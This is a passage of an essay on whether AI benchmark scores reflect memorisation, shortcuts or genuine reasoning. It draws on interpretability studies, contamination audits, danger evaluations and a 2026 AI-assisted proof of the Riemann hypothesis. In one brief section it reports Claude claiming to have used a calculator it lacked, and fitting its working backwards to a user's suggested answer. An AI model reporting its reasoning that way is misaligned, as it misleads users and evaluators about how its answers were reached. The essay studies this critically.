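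Removing the helix from GPT-J damaged its addition about as much as removing its entire representation of the number. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they accept that the dials may be only one of several methods in use. Neither model adds perfectly, as GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, computed 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ended in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works whenever the estimate is off by 4 or less, because the next number with the same last digit is ten away.

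When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

### Memorisation, shortcut or algorithm?

The three accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A circle that repeats every ten represents the last digit, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 would look like a separate heuristic to someone who examined only that neuron.

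*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that together compute a sum. The neurons fall into groups, each of which handles a circle of a different size. The model also uses these neurons for calendar questions. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers inserted its activity from "6 + 8" into a different question about months, it tended to answer February.

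Researchers took the model's activity on some questions about months that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

None of the three accounts describes memorisation, because the models don't seem to retrieve a stored answer to 36 + 59. The heuristics aren't shortcuts in the usual sense either, because they rely on facts that hold outside the test, such as the sum of two even numbers being even, rather than on a quirk of the test. Enough of these rules, applied reliably, would amount to an algorithm.

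Yet Claude's method includes a memorised table of single-digit sums, as do Levesque's pamphlet for adding in a closed room and the method most people learn at school. Claude also uses the table in text that contains no written sum. For example, the part that responds to 6 + 9 was active when Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, Claude gave the year as 1998.

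However, Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that a model reads as a single unit (up to 1,000 for Llama 3), and the other two studies of addition used numbers below 100. A method that works in that range may not work on twenty-digit numbers, so these experiments don't show whether a model can add in general.

A model can also take two routes at once. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and researchers could make it answer Sacramento by replacing Texas with California inside the model. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which may be a memorised association. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found evidence that models use rough rules to compare quantities, but couldn't rule out that the same model also computes the comparison exactly. In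 such cases a tester can at best estimate how much each route contributed.

### Locating a memorised answer

Researchers have also tried to find where recall happens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had memorised many of the MATH-500 problems, and training with random rewards raised their scores on that test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the mathematics version of the model before and after training with uninformative or wrong rewards. After training, the model predicted the MATH-500 answers better but the text as a whole worse, as we would expect if it was getting better at recalling answers and worse at processing language.

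They then copied the neurons' activity from the retrained model into the original, one layer at a time. The original answered correctly when they copied layers before layer 21, but at layer 21 the effect suddenly dropped. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval. Copying earlier layers had worked about as well, so this conclusion depends partly on their other measurements. They could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. Its performance on a clean test didn't depend on those neurons in the same way.

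This is good evidence that something specific to the contaminated tests affected the scores, but it is less certain that the whole effect came from memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the retraining and right afterwards. But the model also improved slightly on the clean test, which they attribute to factors such as better formatting, and it may have got some of the "leaked" questions right for the same reason.

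Other researchers have looked for a general sign of recall. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls the balance between reasoning and memory. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that one direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions about facts. But that doesn't show whether a model solved or remembered a mathematics problem when it could have done either, which is what we need to know when we suspect contamination.

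There may not always be a sharp difference to find. In much of a network, each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers and adds up the results, as in

y = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃

where each x is an input and each v is a stored list of numbers. We can read this as combining the inputs to compute something new, or as using each input to retrieve a stored item. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) argues that both readings are legitimate, and leaves open whether any fact about the mechanism could separate them sharply.

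### Does written reasoning show the route?

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, so the text a model writes before it answers is often their only evidence of how it reached the answer. Grading this text reveals problems that can't be seen from the answer alone, such as the guesses Ren and colleagues found behind correct solutions and the odd rules behind some correct ConceptARC grids.

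A grader can confirm that a model's written steps are valid, and anyone can then rely on them, but this doesn't show that the model reached its answer that way. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 would get full marks from a teacher, but it doesn't correctly describe what the model did. Claude also wrote the explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped. When a model writes out its steps first, it can use them to reach the answer.

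Even then, the text may be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, and found that it did work out the root of 64, as it had written. Another problem involved the cosine of 23,423, which Claude couldn't calculate. In one attempt it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8.

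When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to fit it, but in the square-root problem it always got 8. Anyone can run this test without looking inside the model.

Models can also do more than they write down. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a model working through a chain of true-or-false statements. When its written reasoning was suppressed, the intermediate results could still be distinguished in its internal activity at the points where the model needed them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models sometimes solved school mathematics problems without writing any steps. The study tested whether they were remembering or calculating silently by changing either the meaning of the questions or only their wording, as in Harding and Sharadin's behavioural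 test.

Conversely, a model's apparent reasoning may be a way of remembering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models answered more factual questions correctly when they could reason first, and that most of the gain came from better recall, not from breaking the question into steps. Mentioning related facts helped, and so did generating more text, which gave the model more computation. But models that invented facts along the way were more likely to get the answer wrong. A grader who saw a page of working before a correct answer might credit the model with reasoning when the working had mainly helped it recall the answer.

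### What a known mechanism leaves open

All this evidence comes from fairly small models or simple tasks. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic wrote that it took a few hours to understand what happened with a prompt of only tens of words, and current models may write thousands of words before they answer. Freiesleben noted that such results are too narrow to satisfy Borsboom's causal account of validity for anything as broad as reasoning.

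Failing to find an algorithm in a model is also weak evidence that it memorised its answers. Networks that had learned modular multiplication once seemed to use a much messier method than those that had learned addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been analysing the multiplication networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool revealed a simple method, in which the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition.

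On a clock with seven numbers, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The number 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents 2 and 4 to get 6. The sixth power is 1, which matches direct multiplication, because 2 times 4 is 8 and 8 wraps around to 1.

A network that multiplies this way has to store each number's place in the list. Before pocket calculators, engineers multiplied in much the same way, using printed tables of logarithms. People still considered them able to multiply, but a teacher testing long multiplication would have had good reason to take the tables away.

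## When does the route matter to someone who uses the score?

Whether the route behind a benchmark score matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. People use scores to choose a system for a job, judge how dangerous it is, forecast progress or support a scientific claim about reasoning.

### Choosing a system for a job

Zhu notes that leaderboard rankings influence what organisations buy. A buyer wants to know how often a model will be right on the buyer's own tasks, so the route to the score matters to the extent that those tasks differ from the test.

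Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort claims, and the model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 50% of new ones. If a share n of the company's claims are new to the model, its expected accuracy is

0.9(1 − n) + 0.5n = 0.9 − 0.4n

The first model would be right on 86% of cases if 10% of them are new, and on 66% if 60% are new. It would score 90% on a benchmark of familiar cases, whichever kind of buyer is reading the score. Such a benchmark could also lead some buyers to choose the wrong model. The table adds a second model, which is right on 80% of familiar cases and 75% of new ones.

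| Share of new cases | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 86% | 79.5% |
| 60% | 66% | 77% |

The second model is the better choice when more than about 29% of the claims are new, although it would score ten points lower on the benchmark.

Which cases count as new depends on the route. If the model memorised answers, a new case is one that isn't close to anything it has stored. If it uses a shortcut, a new case is one where the shortcut fails, and it may look ordinary to the company's staff. They may therefore be unable to estimate n by reading their files.

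The company can avoid the problem by testing the model on its own recent claims. A random sample of 200 contains the right mix of familiar and new cases, and would measure an accuracy of 86% to within about five points. The company then doesn't need to know the route, at least until its work changes. If the company starts insuring pets, the old sample will be a poor guide, and it would help to know whether the model had been applying the policy's terms or matching claims to similar past ones.

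Hospitals have a harder time because many medical benchmarks consist of questions from licensing exams. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps in their validity. Ruling out wrong routes such as memorisation wouldn't necessarily close these gaps. An exam question usually sets out the relevant facts, but patients often don't, so a model could derive every exam answer properly and still do badly in a clinic.

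### Judging danger

Memorised answers should be discounted much less when an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone cause harm. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about making dangerous chemicals, but it had memorised 40 of those answers from published sources. An evaluator who excluded the memorised items would report 30 right out of 60, or 50%. But someone planning an attack could get all 70 answers from the model, and instructions that work are just as dangerous when the model has memorised them.

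OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards, sets thresholds by what people could do with a model. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Recall may be enough for that, because the methods already exist. A model can reach the higher level, "Critical", by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. No stored answer exists for a new threat, so a score based on recall is weak evidence that a model has reached this level.

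The framework also compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021. This seems right, because a model that repeats the first result of a web search adds little danger. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. The plans written with the model scored about 2.5 times as high. A trial like this measures how much the model helps, whether the help comes from recall or reasoning.

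It also guards against overestimating how dangerous a model is. A model may have memorised that the answer to question 17 is B without being able to explain the procedure that B describes. A developer who relied on its score might block ordinary questions about biology, which would inconvenience students and doctors without protecting anyone.

OpenAI also uses coding scores in its decisions, and it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer gives for thinking a system is safe enough to release. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look less capable, which makes the safety case too reassuring.

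How much to discount a recalled or copied fix depends on the danger being assessed. If the worry is that models will speed up their own development, it shouldn't count for much, because remembering how programmers fixed an old bug in Django wouldn't help a model invent better ways to train AI. But an agent that looks up a published security flaw can use it against anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. Success after repeated attempts also counts for more in hacking than in most jobs, because an attacker who uses a model to break into a computer can reliably tell when an attempt has worked.

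An evaluator could therefore publish one score that counts solutions reached by any route, which is closer to what an attacker could get from the model on familiar targets. The evaluator could also publish a score for unseen problems with retrieval blocked, as a better guide to unfamiliar targets.

### Forecasting progress

Forecasters care more about how fast a score rises than how high it is, and growing exposure to a test can look like growing ability. Suppose three successive models each correctly answer 95% of the questions they saw in training and 50% of the others. If each model saw more of the test than the one before, scores will rise even though the models are no better at unseen questions.

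| Model | Share of the test it has seen | Accuracy on unseen questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% | 54.5% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 63.5% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |

A forecaster who extended the line would predict 81.5% for the fourth model, although scores have risen only because the models have seen more of the test. Suppose the developer cleans its data, so that the fourth model has seen only 10% of the test, and also improves the model enough to raise accuracy on unseen questions to 60%. The score falls to 63.5%, and the forecaster may report that the models are getting worse.

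Constant exposure causes a smaller error in the other direction. If every model has seen 30% of the test and gets the same share of those questions right, a real gain of ten points on unseen questions raises the score by only seven.

OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to forecast progress in software engineering, and says such forecasting is part of its Preparedness Framework. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, more slowly than before. OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, and its audit found both faulty tests and contamination. These distort the trend in opposite directions, because faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them.

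OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. That conclusion is stronger than its evidence, because OpenAI didn't measure how much of the six-point rise came from memorisation. But the audit was a good enough reason to stop extrapolating from the trend in scores.

Comparing many benchmarks doesn't remove the difficulty. In Zhu's analysis of twelve, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models benefit from better methods, but they also have later training data, which is likely to contain more of the older tests. Zhu acknowledges that some of the variation linked to release date reflects real progress. To find out how much, someone would have to give old and new models a test that none of them had seen.

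### Scientific claims about reasoning

The route matters when a score is used to support a scientific claim about reasoning, because a model can score well without doing the reasoning being studied. Alaa and colleagues mention two kinds of claim in research on medical models, that a model encodes clinical knowledge and that it reasons like a physician. If a model answers exam questions by recalling facts from textbooks, its score is decent evidence that it encodes clinical knowledge but almost no evidence that it reasons like a physician.

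The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that has been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says this has removed one of the main motivations for the work. He still thinks it is worth trying to understand how people find proofs. A language model's success is enough for someone who wants a theorem, but it doesn't show how a person would have thought of the proof.

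A scientist may also learn from answers that a buyer would reject. For example, o3 gave the intended rule for a ConceptARC puzzle but the wrong grid.

### A proof that nobody could have memorised

Some results are valuable however someone found them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

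The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on the basis of four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
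2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another check, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions.

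None of these checks depends on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. If Claude had guessed the crucial step after a billion failures, the theorem would still be true. Mathematicians have also written hundreds of papers about what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now treat those results as proven without knowing how the proof was found.

Asking a model only whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true would have been a very poor test, because most mathematicians already believed it and the model could have answered correctly by repeating the common opinion. But it could not have recited a proof that didn't exist. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft of another proof without AI, and a few mathematicians had been reading it for months, but it did not become public until hours after Alpöge's announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*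 (Torres, 2026) reports that readers soon found problems in the draft.

A problem is sometimes listed as open only because the person keeping the list hasn't heard of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Finding them was useful, but it was answer retrieval. A problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis couldn't be wrongly listed as open in this way, because mathematicians would know about a published proof.

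Memory still helped. Goldberg (2026) writes in *Mathematics and AI* that a key reason for the models' success is that they have taken in all past work in mathematics, which no person can do. According to Torres, one number theorist said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So a model that solves an open problem can't have memorised the answer, but it may have memorised parts of it. This is a weak objection to crediting the model, because human mathematicians also build on published theorems, and the hard part was finding a combination that nobody had found in 167 years.

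### Is solving a problem only a proxy?

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement about AI companies. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and that the companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

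Their argument is about validity. In the past, they say, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. If a company rushes out a solution and moves on to the next problem, the solution may be correct without anyone understanding the subject better.

So far the Riemann proof fits this description. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It is over 200 times shorter and passed the same kinds of checks, but a shorter proof isn't necessarily an explanation. Rubinstein has used several AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and didn't prove any of them outright. The Lean and Mathlib communities also left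 explaining the proof's new ideas to future work.

A failed attempt at a problem can also build understanding. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says in part that two cubes never add up to another cube. He listed the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the next differences were always 6. He made no progress on the theorem and would have scored zero on a benchmark, but he later understood this part of mathematics much better because he had discovered it himself.

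Gowers nevertheless declined to sign the statement. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, and that for those at one end the solution is the goal and understanding is a means to it. He doesn't want to tell them they have the wrong temperament.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. He argues that without it, people can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply send questions to mathematicians or a machine and collect the answers. This seems right about research in general, though it is less of a worry for a problem that mathematicians had already stated precisely and wanted to settle.

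Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding changes. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted human ones. They may well do so, but that would support the medallists' view that understanding comes from the work people do after the problem is solved.

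### How much ability does the proof show?

This one correct proof is enough to show that an expert working with Claude can solve a problem that had defeated everyone else. It is less clear how much credit belongs to Claude alone. In a *Quanta Magazine* article that Torres summarises, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding the model with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance. But a prompt may also contain some expertise. Goldberg's example of a prompt that now solves difficult problems includes suggestions about which earlier results to build on.

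A list of proved theorems also can't show how likely the model is to solve the next problem, because it leaves out the failed attempts. If a company tries its model on 10,000 open problems and the model solves 400, all 400 theorems are still proved, but the success rate is 4%.

In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models were not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have produced far more results. OpenAI's October release weakened this argument, and Gowers had warned that his remarks would soon be out of date. But even a large number of new theorems wouldn't show that models are better at everything mathematicians do, such as choosing which questions to ask.

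Outside mathematics the inference is even weaker. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams considers this possibility, but also that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. One reason to expect some difference is that Lean can check a model's proof within minutes or hours, while a seating plan isn't tested until the wedding itself.

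The proof is a reason to distrust confident predictions of what AI can't do. Williams reports that a panel of expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050.

However, the Riemann hypothesis can't serve as the same test again. The proof is public, so the next generation of models may train on it, and a model that proves the hypothesis in 2027 may only be reproducing Claude's proof. Researchers who want to measure ability this way will need a supply of open problems, and they should choose the list before any model tries them so that failures count too.
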